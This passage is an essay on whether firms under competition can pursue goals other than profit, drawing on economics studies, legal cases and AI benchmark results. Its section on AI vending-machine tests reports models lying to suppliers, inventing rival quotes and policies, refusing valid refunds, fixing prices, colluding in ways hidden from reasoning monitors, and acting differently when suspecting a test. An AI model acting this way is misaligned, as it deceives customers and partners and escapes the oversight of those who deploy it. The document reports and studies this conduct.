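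AI could make it much easier to keep an owner's goals from drifting. Software can compare copies of an instruction and correct errors, so an objective could survive for centuries with almost no change, which no family or board could promise. But the owner might regret an instruction that nobody could revise. She would do better to have the AI system gather resources and keep her in control of them, so she could decide later how to use them. That would protect her ability to choose, but her own values could still drift.

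### Goals that cannot use the winning means

Some goals can't be postponed, so they involve continuing costs from the start. Money invested for 50 years will not feed people who are hungry today, and a firm that wants to treat its current staff well has to do so while they work there.

Other goals rule out the winning strategy. An owner who objects to lying gives up part of what she wanted if she copies a rival's fraud, even if she becomes honest later. Carlsmith uses "locusts" for agents that want only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted to use that galaxy, even to make paperclips, would destroy it by copying the strategy. He distinguishes this from an ordinary arms race, in which both sides would rather spend less and could gain from an agreement. The locust has no reason to agree,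 because it loses nothing it values by wasting resources.

A rival who cares less about the damage can have an advantage even when both sides have the same weapons. Suppose A values her own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and both being ruined at 0. B values his own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. A moves first and can attack, wait or give way. An attack has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If A waits, B then has the same three options, and if both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

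B would attack, because attacking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to him and waiting is worth only 1.5. A can work this out. For her, attacking is worth 1.8, waiting for B's attack is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and giving way is worth 2. So she gives way, although she could have done everything that B could. Strategy-stealing is most secure in contests where one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, but here both can lose.

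Christiano lists other conditions under which the argument fails. AI systems and institutions may be easier to build when they pursue goals whose success is easy to check, and people may be easier to coordinate around simple goals. Some values need living people to decide eventually how resources should be used, so holders of those values have to protect those people throughout the competition, which a rival with a fixed goal does not have to do. It may also be easier to persuade others to adopt some values than others. *Should we expect the future to be good?* tests Christiano's earlier argument with a model of how groups in a population grow and shrink. The model gives the favourable result he expected under some assumptions, but that result is no longer guaranteed when the population includes fanatics.

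Copying a strategy also requires someone to understand it. If a rival's AI system finds a plan that no person can understand, an owner can match it only by trusting her own system to do something she cannot understand either. She then faces the same problem as the board, which has to approve proposals it cannot assess.

Whether the freight directors can compete and keep their goal therefore depends on what they want for the town. If they want its residents to be better off, they can close the depot, invest the profits and send money later, though some residents will have moved away or died by then. If they want the town to remain a place where people work in freight, copying their competitors would defeat that goal, because it would mean closing the depot.

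## How much latitude managers keep in competitive industries

In the models, owners can pursue something other than profit only while they have a surplus that competitors cannot take away. It is hard to tell from a company's accounts how much of its surplus the managers could safely give up. Economists have therefore studied cases where a new law or a tariff cut suddenly changed the pressure on managers, and compared what different firms did next.

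### When takeovers became harder

Between 1985 and 1991, US states passed 30 laws that made hostile takeovers harder. A raider who borrowed to buy a company often needed its assets to pay off the debt. Under the new laws, a shareholder whose stake passed a set threshold had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or buying its assets. Managers then had less reason to fear a takeover if they let profits slip.

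Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, followed 10,960 firms from 1976 to 1995. Each law covered the firms incorporated in the state that passed it, and only about 38% of firms had their headquarters in their state of incorporation. The researchers could therefore account for local conditions and industry trends when comparing firms that came under a new law with firms that did not.

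The study measured competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of all firms' squared market shares. The index averaged 0.067 in the most competitive fifth of industries, about what an industry with fifteen equal firms would score. It averaged 0.479 in the least competitive fifth, close to the 0.5 that two equal firms would score.

After a law passed, return on assets (operating income as a percentage of total assets) fell by 0.6 percentage points on average, against a typical level of about 7.4%. The drop was only 0.1 points in the most competitive fifth of industries, but 1.5 points in the least competitive fifth. For a company with $1 billion in assets, those drops would reduce annual operating income by $1 million and $15 million, respectively.

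Companies in concentrated industries could survive earning less, but the threat of a takeover had kept their managers from letting earnings fall. Removing that threat made almost no difference in competitive industries, presumably because competition was already constraining managers there.

The managers do not seem to have used their new freedom for ambitious projects, since capital spending and acquisitions stayed about the same. Wages, overheads and input costs rose, but only in the less competitive industries. Giroud and Mueller conclude that managers wanted what the economist John Hicks called a "quiet life" and so avoided haggling with suppliers, unions and their own departments.

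Managers might have raised wages because they thought workers deserved more money, but that wouldn't explain why suppliers and head office got more too. A desire for a quiet life fits the whole pattern better. But *Corporate Governance, Product Market Competition, and Equity Prices* (Giroud and Mueller, 2011) finds that poorly governed firms in noncompetitive industries also make more acquisitions that destroy value, so some managers may have wanted to run a bigger company.

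The evidence that the laws caused the drop in profits is fairly good. Profits did not fall in the year before a law passed, as they might have if struggling firms had lobbied for protection. States often acted under pressure from a single company that faced a takeover, such as Dayton Hudson (now Target) in Minnesota, but leaving those companies out does not affect the results. Share prices in the more concentrated industries also fell by about 0.5% around the time newspapers first reported the laws.

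However, the study measures changes in slack, not its level. Giroud and Mueller think it quite plausible that every industry has some minimum amount of slack. The study would not have detected a firm in a competitive industry that spent 1% of its assets on a cause both before and after the law. The index can also overstate competition where markets are local. If every city has one cement company, the national industry looks competitive even though each company has a local monopoly.

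### Discretion ratings and the influence of chief executives

Management researchers have studied managers' latitude more directly. In 1987 Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein traced managers' discretion to the industry, the organization and the manager's own character. *Managerial Discretion* (Wangrow, Schepker and Barker, 2015) reviews the research that followed, most of which concerns the industry.

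Researchers in this tradition use an industry's characteristics to rate how much discretion its managers have. They expect managers to have more options where competitors sell very different products, the market is growing and demand is volatile, and fewer where regulation is heavy, a few firms dominate, or suppliers and buyers are powerful. Within a firm, spare cash and unused borrowing capacity add to discretion, while age, size and heavy investment in plant reduce it. A manager who thinks that events are outside anyone's control will also see fewer options than a colleague in the same job who doesn't.

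These ratings treat a concentrated industry as one with little discretion, whereas the takeover study found the most slack in such industries. The ratings probably measure how many strategies a manager could try, while the takeover study measures how much money a manager could forgo. A local cement monopoly may have only one sensible way to make cement but plenty of money to spend on the town. The money usually matters more for the choice of a final goal.

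Another line of research estimates how much chief executives affect their companies' results. Researchers collect the returns of many firms over 15 or 20 years and calculate how much of the variation goes with the calendar year, then with the industry, the company and finally the individual chief executive. Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?*, cite these results for return on assets in one US sample:

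| Source of variation | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Calendar year | 4% |
| Industry | 12% |
| Company | 19% |
| Chief executive | 13% |
| Unexplained | 52% |

The estimated effect of chief executives is larger in soaps and toiletries than in shipbuilding, and larger in the United States than in Japan. In Quigley and Hambrick's data on 1,015 US firms, chief executives accounted for 7.8% of the variation in return on assets in 1950–1969 and 15.7% in 1990–2009, while the industry's share fell from 16.1% to 3.5%.

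Estimates of how much of the variation in company performance is due to chief executives depend heavily on the method. Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, list earlier US estimates ranging from 8.7% to 31.6%. They argue that the usual method gives chief executives too little credit because it compares each of them with a company average that includes their own results. By that method, Louis Gerstner, who is widely credited with saving IBM, rates as a poor chief executive. Their alternative method produces a much larger effect, and its estimates for low-, medium- and high-discretion industries are closer to what the theory of discretion predicts.

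Even a large effect on performance would not show that chief executives can choose their company's goals. If they all wanted to maximize profit but some were better at it than others, the measured effect could still be large. The measure can also miss real differences in goals. If two chief executives both earned a return of 8%, but one kept an old depot open and paid for it by doing without a lavish headquarters, the measured effect would be zero. A chief executive who gave up 2 points of return to help a town would look the same as one who lost 2 points through incompetence.

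The unexplained half includes luck and anything else that changes a company's results from one year to the next, so it doesn't measure managers' freedom either.

Chief executives who have more influence over results can have less freedom to neglect them. Quigley and Hambrick note that chief executives are much more likely to be dismissed in settings where they have more discretion, and that US boards became more willing to fire them over the decades in which their measured effect on results grew. A board that thinks the chief executive makes a big difference has more reason to replace one who gives up profit.

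### Responsible conduct under tougher competition

Spending on workers, communities or the environment beyond what the law requires looks more like a choice of goal. If such spending is a luxury, tougher competition should reduce it. But firms might also use it to attract customers and staff, and then competition could increase it.

Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, studies 34 large cuts in US import tariffs, which lowered the tariff from 2.6% to 1.3% on average. She matches each affected manufacturer with a similar firm whose industry had no such cut, and compares how their social responsibility scores changed over the next three years. The score counts a firm's strengths in areas such as employee relations, product quality and the environment. The affected firms started with an average of 1.75 strengths and gained 0.3 to 0.4 more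 than the matched firms.

*Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Ding, Levine and colleagues, 2020) follows about 1,800 firms as countries tighten or loosen their competition laws, such as rules on mergers and the abuse of dominant positions. The firms' social responsibility scores tend to rise when the laws become stricter. Because the study tracks the same firms over time, permanent differences between countries cannot explain this, though other reforms made at the same time might. Ding, Levine and colleagues call their main result "suggestive".

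*Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?* (Duanmu, Bu and Pittman, 2018) reports the contrary result from Jiangsu, a rich manufacturing province in China. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001 and cut its tariffs, which affected previously protected industries most. Firms in those industries then did worse than other firms on the government's environmental ratings, which gave each firm one of five colours, from green for the cleanest to black for the dirtiest.

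| Study | Source of competition | Firms | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flammer | US tariff cuts from 1992 | 254 manufacturers and 254 matched firms | Responsibility scores rose by 18–23% |
| Ding and colleagues | Competition laws in 48 countries, 2002–2015 | About 1,800 listed firms | One standard deviation of stricter law went with a quarter of a standard deviation more responsibility |
| Duanmu and colleagues | China's entry into the World Trade Organization | Manufacturers in Jiangsu, 2000–2005 | One standard deviation more competition lowered environmental ratings by 16% |

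The Chinese estimate is the least certain of the three. The effect appears only when the researchers allow for separate trends in each city, and even then it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. It is clearer when they account for firms' strategies. Competition lowered the ratings of firms that competed on low costs more than those of firms that tried to make their products distinctive.

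This difference in strategy may explain why the studies disagree. Flammer finds a stronger effect among firms that sell directly to consumers, and the firms in her study directed their extra efforts mainly at customers and employees, less at the environment or society at large. In Ding and colleagues' data, the effect is about twice as large in countries where people care more than usual about the environment and fair treatment. Duanmu and colleagues argue that Chinese buyers in the early 2000s mostly wanted low prices. Firms facing competition seem to behave more responsibly when doing so helps them sell, and less so when it only adds to their costs.

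If so, the positive results do not show that firms are free to choose their purpose. If the freight company's customers would pay enough extra to cover the cost of keeping its old depot, even directors who cared only about profit would keep it. Responsibility would then be a means to profit, like a manager's sales bonus. When Jeffrey Immelt was chief executive of General Electric, he said, in a remark that Flammer quotes, that the company ran its environmental programme for business reasons from the first day and that "it was never about corporate social responsibility".

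Ding and colleagues also found that stricter laws had more than twice as large an effect on firms that already had a lot of market power, which supports this interpretation. Those firms could probably have afforded to be more responsible before, but many did so only when the law exposed them to more competition. Firms that had trouble raising money responded less, so even responsibility that pays for itself in the long run requires some money up front.

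Some firms in these studies may have sincerely wanted to treat people well and found that competition also gave them a commercial reason to do it. But that goal is tested only when acting responsibly lowers a firm's profit, and average scores do not show how often firms carry on anyway.

### Competition and morals in experiments

Experiments can separate competition from other differences between markets. In one well-known study, Falk and Szech found that people were more willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with other designs gave mixed results.

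Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked many research teams to design their own tests. They randomly chose 50 of the 95 submitted designs, and 45 of those teams delivered a working experiment. The organizers then randomly assigned each of 18,123 online participants to one design, and to a version of it with or without competition.

The designs differed greatly. In one, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, and the researchers measured how much they exaggerated. The competitive version paid a bonus for reporting a higher score than someone else. In a second design, people competed for a £10 prize at a tedious task and then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, they received symbolic medals for their performance and could then pay a little to increase or reduce other players' money.

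On average, competition reduced moral behaviour by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144), which is a small effect. If the behaviour follows a bell curve, a random participant who faced no competition would behave more morally than a random participant who did about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 30% of designs. Individually, seven designs showed a negative effect at the 5% level, two showed a positive one and 36 showed no clear effect. The average effect was also unclear in the half of the designs that other teams rated most highly.

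Bad behaviour helped people win in 26 of the designs. The researchers found no strong evidence that competition did more harm in those designs than in the others, but they had limited power to detect a difference.

These experiments test whether competition changes how people behave over a few minutes, when they have little to lose. They don't test selection, because nobody goes out of business. If cheating lowers costs and nobody is caught, a few dishonest firms could eventually take over a market, even if competition tempted no one else to cheat. So a small effect in the laboratory is compatible with a large effect in an industry. The effect could also be smaller in an industry than in the laboratory, since a firm with repeat customers may lose more by cheating than an anonymous participant does.

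### Firms owned by foundations

An *enterprise foundation*, or industrial foundation, is a non-profit body that controls a business. It has no owners who could claim the profits, its board usually appoints its own successors, and a corporate raider cannot buy it. Foundations or similar bodies own at least part of Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg, Bosch and Rolex. If competition eliminated every firm whose owners do not seek the highest profit, such companies should be disappearing.

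Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, followed 394 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012. Of these, 1.5% closed or disappeared into another company, compared with 2.8% of other firms. Foundation-owned companies were much larger on average, but the difference remained when the researchers compared only large firms, though not when they compared foundation-owned companies with family firms alone. The foundation-owned companies also borrowed less. Their owners' capital covered 52% of assets, compared with 42% at other firms. This fits Dutta and Radner's model, in which owners who take less money out of a firm give it a better chance of lasting.

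The evidence on profits is mixed. Draheim and Franke (2017) find that German foundation-owned firms perform slightly worse than comparable companies and employ more people for their size, but have similar wages, hiring and firing. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) covers an international sample of 296 listed firms from 2001 to 2020, 97 of them controlled by foundations. The foundation-owned firms earned a return on assets 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than otherwise similar firms. They were also more likely to state a purpose beyond profit, and weaker evidence suggests that they cut fewer jobs after the 2008 financial crisis.

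These results do not show that foundation ownership makes companies more profitable, because a founder is more likely to give a foundation a thriving company than a failing one. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that few founders could have predicted their companies' success that early. But a sample like this would leave out companies that failed or were sold early on, however long the average holding period. Several enterprise foundations also helped to fund the research. The study concludes only that this form of ownership can compete financially with the usual ones. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review, likewise calls it financially sustainable, but warns that it depends on good governance.

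Companies can last for decades in ordinary markets under owners with little personal interest in profit, which is enough to pass the survival test. Whether they pass the difference test depends partly on how the owners use the money. The Zeiss Foundation, for example, uses its income to meet the company's need for capital, share the surplus with employees, and support research and community projects. A foundation could therefore run its company much as a profit-seeking owner would and still have very different effects on the world, as the strategy-stealing argument suggests. The larger workforces in Germany suggest that ownership sometimes also affects how the business itself operates.

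A non-profit owner might even be an advantage, because patients cannot easily judge the quality of a medicine and may prefer to buy from a company whose owners would gain little by cheating them. Schröder and Thomsen find that foundation-owned firms do especially well in the life sciences, as this theory predicts. An ordinary company could easily copy a rival's recycling programme, but it could copy this advantage only if its owners gave up their claim to the profits. In such a market, competition could favour a goal other than profit.

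It is mostly the founder who chooses that goal. Once the founder has given the company to a foundation, usually permanently, the foundation's charter binds later boards to its purpose. This protects the purpose from a board that would rather have the money, but it also restricts a board that thinks the purpose is mistaken. Foundation ownership is therefore better evidence that a goal can survive competition than that current leaders can choose a new one.

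### What the studies do not measure

None of these studies changed a firm's final goal and then observed whether the firm survived. The takeover laws changed how secure managers were in their jobs, and the tariff cuts changed the competition they faced, but managers presumably wanted much the same things as before. In the studies of chief executives and foundations, differences in goals are mixed up with differences in ability, wealth and luck, because boards choose chief executives and founders choose whether to set up a foundation. A direct test would randomly assign goals to similar firms in the same industry and follow them for decades, which nobody is likely to do.

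The studies also record only the latitude that managers used. A manager who can afford to keep a depot open but doesn't want to will close it, just as a manager with no choice would. Most of the managers in these studies probably wanted profit, an easier life or a bigger company, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what someone with a different goal could have done in the same job.

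## What the goal of profit leaves undecided

Managers need money to spare if they want to give up profit for a cause. But even those who want only profit have to decide how to earn it, and the goal often doesn't determine how. If keeping the freight company's depot looked about as profitable as closing it, the directors could keep it out of attachment to the town without knowingly giving up profit. This is *underdetermination*, where the goal and what the directors know don't together settle which action is best.

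### Why "make a profit" does not name a strategy

Suppose the company could open a route to a factory that may expand. The route would earn $4 million if the factory expands and lose $1 million if it doesn't. Using the trucks elsewhere would earn $1 million either way, so the route has the higher expected profit only if the chance of expansion is above 40%. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. If nobody has good grounds for choosing between estimates of 30% and 50%, two directors who both want profit could vote different ways without either making a mistake.

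Rules for deciding without probabilities can also lead to different choices. A board that guards against the worst outcome would turn the route down, but one that minimizes its largest possible regret would open it, because staying away could mean missing $3 million in profit, while opening it could leave the company only $2 million worse off. Alchian made a similar point in the article that set out his selection argument, where he wrote that each action brings a range of possible profits and that a firm cannot maximize a range.

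Which choice is most profitable also depends on the time horizon. Suppose the company could raise its prices and earn $3 million a year for three years, until its customers found other carriers, and $1 million a year after that. If it left prices alone, it would earn $2 million every year. Raising prices earns more over five years ($11 million against $10 million) but less over ten ($16 million against $20 million). Economists would discount future profits at a market rate of interest, and leaving prices alone is then better at any rate below about 26%. But to use this method, the board has to trust a forecast of what its customers will do years from now. "Maximize the present value of all future profits" is also a more precise instruction than "make a profit", and a manager who expects to leave in five years might not follow it.

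Even a board with good forecasts and a fixed horizon can have several strategies that do about equally well. Daniel Levinthal's *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997) models a firm as a set of choices, where the payoff from each can depend on the others. Each combination of choices is like a place on a map, with profit as its height. If the choices don't interact, the map has one peak, and every firm that keeps improving ends up there. Interactions create many peaks, and firms that improve by changing one thing at a time stop at different ones depending on where they began.

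For the freight company, suppose that the depot is one of three linked choices:

| Depot | Drivers | Service | Annual profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town | Employees | Premium | $10 million |
| Central | Contractors | Low-cost | $10 million |
| Any other combination | | | $6 million |

The company earns $6 million with a town depot, contract drivers and a low-cost service. If the board considers one change at a time, it will find that closing the depot raises profit to $10 million, while neither hiring drivers as employees nor offering a premium service raises profit by itself. The board would conclude that profit requires closing the depot. But making the other two changes together would also raise profit to $10 million and keep the depot open. The board would miss this option because it considered each change separately, and a director who cared about the town would have had a reason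 to search further.

Herbert Simon questioned whether profit is usually the goal. In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), he argued that a decision in an organization normally has to satisfy many requirements at once, and that calling one of them "the goal" is partly convention. A manufacturer looking for the cheapest animal feed that meets certain nutritional standards would name low cost as its goal, but the standards do as much to determine the mix. A freight company that treats profit as one requirement among several might require at least $8 million a year. Both of the good combinations meet that minimum, so something other than profit has to decide between them. Competition can raise the minimum until only one plan meets it, and how soon this happens depends on the company's spare resources.

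### What US law lets directors decide

US courts leave most of these decisions to directors. Under the *business judgment rule*, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts this presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest, the court will not judge whether the decision was good.

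In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball team sued because the team, unlike its competitors, refused to install lights and play night games at home. He alleged that the team's president thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect of night games on the neighbourhood. An Illinois appeals court dismissed the case. It reasoned that the state of the neighbourhood might matter to the team in the long run, and that directors need not give up their own judgment because other companies have decided differently.

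The legal scholar Einer Elhauge goes further in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (2005), arguing that US law lets managers sacrifice some profit and that the business judgment rule makes this unavoidable. Managers can describe almost any sacrifice as an investment in goodwill, so a court that wanted to prevent every sacrifice would have to second-guess ordinary business decisions. He also points to rules that openly allow such sacrifices, including state laws that let directors consider employees and communities. He considers this discretion useful because managers feel social and moral pressures that scattered shareholders do not.

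Other lawyers read the law more strictly. Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, argued in 2015 that directors there must treat shareholders' welfare as their only end and may consider other interests only as a means to it. *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) supports him. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, the controlling shareholders of the classified advertising site craigslist, ran it largely as a community service. They adopted a poison pill, a defensive measure, to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from ever changing that. A Delaware court struck the measure down, holding that a company with other shareholders who want a return cannot pursue purely philanthropic ends. The court did not order craigslist to raise its prices or sell more advertising.

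A board that keeps a depot open is therefore fairly safe in court if it says that local goodwill will pay off, but not if it says it doesn't care about the return. AI could weaken this protection. Directors can keep a depot open for mixed reasons that they never spell out, but to get an AI system to keep it open, they may have to write down how much profit they would give up, and a shareholder could use that in court. Even if the law lets a company give up profit, the company could not afford to do so under enough competitive pressure.

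### One instruction given to many AI models

Researchers can give many AI agents the same profit goal in the same market and compare what they do, which would be very hard with human managers. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School (2026) did this with 20 commercially available models, as described in Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*. Each model ran a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500 and a few snacks and drinks. It had to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and answer complaints. In some runs it worked alone, and in others four agents shared a market and could email each other.

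The researchers told the agents to maximize profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. Agents refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal product variation, invented company policies to avoid processing returns, and fixed prices. Three of them formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke down when one found another undercutting the agreed prices. The agents also paid for the text they processed, so careful thought cost them money. Some stopped weighing each refund request and dismissed most of them, often without reading them properly.

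Soltes and Jung worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* includes the instructions for its own version of the test. The model must maximize its bank balance over one year and will be "judged solely" on that balance. This settles the time horizon and makes profit something to maximize, which leaves much less open than most boards do. Models still behaved very differently. The table below gives their average balances after a year without competitors, along with conduct that Andon Labs reported from those runs or from contests between models:

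| Model | Average balance alone | Reported conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six contests |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented rival quotes and paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
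| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but never colluded |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices and paid refunds |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5, for instance, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged those lower prices. In another run, it claimed to be paying $1.00 for a soda that cost it $1.35, and the new supplier matched the invented price.

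So lying sometimes worked, but the models could do well without it. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying. GPT-5.5 earned less than Opus 4.7 when each ran alone, but Andon Labs reported that it earned more when the two competed, while giving honest quotes and refunding every customer who asked. Andon Labs' only reservation was that GPT-5.5 had taken part in price cartels. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that in later contests GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation to collude. Claude Fable 5, the only model in those contests that proposed price-fixing, finished last.

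Opus 5 also lost to a model that treated customers better. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six contests, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The article presents $11,182 as Opus 5's result against rivals, but Andon Labs' figures show that this was its average when it ran alone. In the July contest, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000 and GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400, according to the Japanese news aggregator TechFeed.

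The models differ in skill as well as honesty, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of either or show that honesty pays. Opus 4.8 dropped the deceptive tactics of earlier Claude models and earned much less than they had. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) attributes this partly to incompetence. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and often left its machine mostly empty. Some of the gaps between models are also small compared with the variation between runs. Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 on either side of Opus 5's average.

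The models may behave differently when real people are affected. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip refunds because the customers were part of the simulation. Claude Fable 5.2 had read about the test in a paper and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th. In at least one contest, the instructions combined the profit goal with a threat to shut down less profitable agents, according to a reference page titled *Andon Labs*. The threat put the models closer to the position of a firm that must earn a profit to survive, but makes it harder to say how they would have behaved with a profit goal alone.

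Andon Labs also tested the goal with real money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where three models each started five businesses with $1,000 per business. The same profit goal led to 15 different companies, including Same Day Funeral Programs, Translated by Tomorrow and Santa Picked Up. All of them lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales but lost about $203 each. Spending very little worked best over 77 hours, but over a year it would guarantee that a business earned nothing.

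### Who fills the gap

These results support the claim that the goal of profit leaves a lot undecided, but they don't show that the people who set the goal benefit from what it leaves undecided. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a board that tells an AI system only to maximize profit keeps formal authority over the goal and gives the system real authority over everything else, including whether to lie to suppliers.

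The board may not notice when its AI's conduct changes. Opus 5 joined or proposed cartels in every contest, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Without changing its instructions, a company that switched from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could have stopped fixing prices, and one that switched from GPT-6 Astra to the much cheaper GPT-6 Sol could have started lying to its suppliers. The developer's training choices influence such conduct more than the board's vote does, and training that rewards competitive success could push that conduct in a particular direction.

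Boards can take back some of this authority by adding requirements, as Simon's account of goals would suggest. TechRepublic recommends telling agents not to make false claims, coordinate prices or refuse valid refunds, and having people review important decisions. Prohibitions are easy to add when the board knows what to forbid, but they cannot cover every tactic a capable system might find. Soltes also notes that many of the expected savings disappear if a person has to be involved in every decision.

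Instructions also don't always control what an AI system does. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents built on the DeepSeek-R1 model repeatedly set prices in a simulated market and tended to settle above the competitive level without any explicit agreement, even when the researchers told them not to collude. The researchers could also steer the agents towards extreme collusion or strong competition in ways that another AI model could not detect from the agents' written reasoning. A board might therefore read its system's reasoning without learning how the system was using its discretion. The simulated market was much simpler than a real one, though the paper argues that the stable competitors and repeated dealings of real markets would make collusion easier.

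### Better predictions and similar advice

Underdetermination might be temporary. If it comes from ignorance, AI systems that predict better should reduce it, and competition would then force every firm to adopt the strategy those systems find. In the freight example, a good enough forecast might show that the central depot, contractors and low-cost service would earn $11 million, while the combination that keeps the town depot would earn $10 million. If rivals learned this too and cut their prices until the better combination only broke even, the other would lose $1 million a year, and the company would again have only one viable option.

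This is probably the strongest reason to expect AI to narrow the choice, but it applies better to questions of cost and demand than to questions about what competitors will do. Suppose two freight companies earn $5 million a year each when both charge high prices and $3 million each when both charge low ones. If one undercuts the other, it earns $7 million in the first year, but then its rival responds and both earn $3 million a year. From the third year onwards, the company that undercut has earned less in total than if it had kept its prices high, so two patient companies that expect each other to match any cut can keep prices high. If each expects the other to charge low prices whatever happens, prices stay low. Either outcome is possible even when both companies know their costs and customers perfectly, so the goal of maximizing profit doesn't determine which one they reach.

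The vending machine results also give little sign that better models are converging on one way of doing business. GPT-6 Sol earned 93% as much as GPT-6 Astra, and one lied while the other didn't. But both may still be far from the best strategy. Epoch AI, a research organization, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's balance. Models that came close to that figure might have to behave more alike, and nobody knows whether the best strategy involves honest dealing.

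Firms could also become more alike if they all take advice from similar models, even if none of them finds the best strategy. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* raises the question of whether firms still decide independently when they delegate to the same AI agent, or to agents trained on similar data. There is some evidence that models share tendencies. In the simulated auctions of *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, models from every major developer formed cartels when told only to maximize profit. The differences between Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 suggest that these tendencies are not fixed, but most firms may end up using one of a few models at any given time.

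Similar advice wouldn't make the alternatives unprofitable, and could make them more profitable. Suppose ten freight companies share two groups of customers, one wanting premium service and the other low prices, and each group supports $50 million of profit in total. With five companies serving each group, every company earns $10 million. If similar advice sends eight of them after the low-price customers, those eight earn $6.25 million each and the other two earn $25 million each. A board that ignored the common advice would do very well, at least until the AI systems adjusted their advice.

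To ignore an AI model's recommendation, a board would have to know that another good strategy existed. Three models may give the same answer only because they were trained on the same material, but directors who consult them may take the agreement as proof that the market leaves them no choice.

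## Organizational slack and what AI does to it

If no equally profitable strategy includes the depot, the company needs money to spare to keep it. *Organizational slack* is whatever a firm has beyond the minimum it needs to keep operating. Richard Cyert and James March, who popularized the idea in 1963, treated a company as a coalition of people with different goals. *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning* (Suzuki, 2013) quotes their definition of slack as the gap between a firm's resources and "the payments required to maintain the coalition". For example, workers have to earn enough to stay, and shareholders enough not to replace the managers.

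Cyert and March argue that slack steadies a company. In good years it absorbs extra income, so people don't come to expect much more. In bad years the company can cut it and still pay everyone what they expect. A company with slack can also afford an arrangement that suits its leaders' values better than it suits the market.

Suzuki separates *unabsorbed* slack, such as cash, from *absorbed* slack, such as excess stock or support staff, which is already part of the firm's costs. Directors can spend cash on anything, but they can free absorbed slack only by selling something or letting someone go. A depot the company doesn't need is also absorbed slack.

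### Managers who like certain costs

Oliver Williamson's 1964 model explains how slack lets managers pursue aims other than profit. In *Microanalytic Business History*, Williamson recalls assuming that managers often effectively controlled their firms and that profit was only one of the things they valued. They also liked large staffs and generous perks. Koutsoyiannis (1975) explains in *O. Williamson's Model of Managerial Discretion* that managers must still earn a minimum profit, which shareholders and the financial market expect as dividends. Managers who pay out less put their jobs at risk. If a firm could earn 20 and its shareholders insist on 8, the managers can divide the other 12 as they please.

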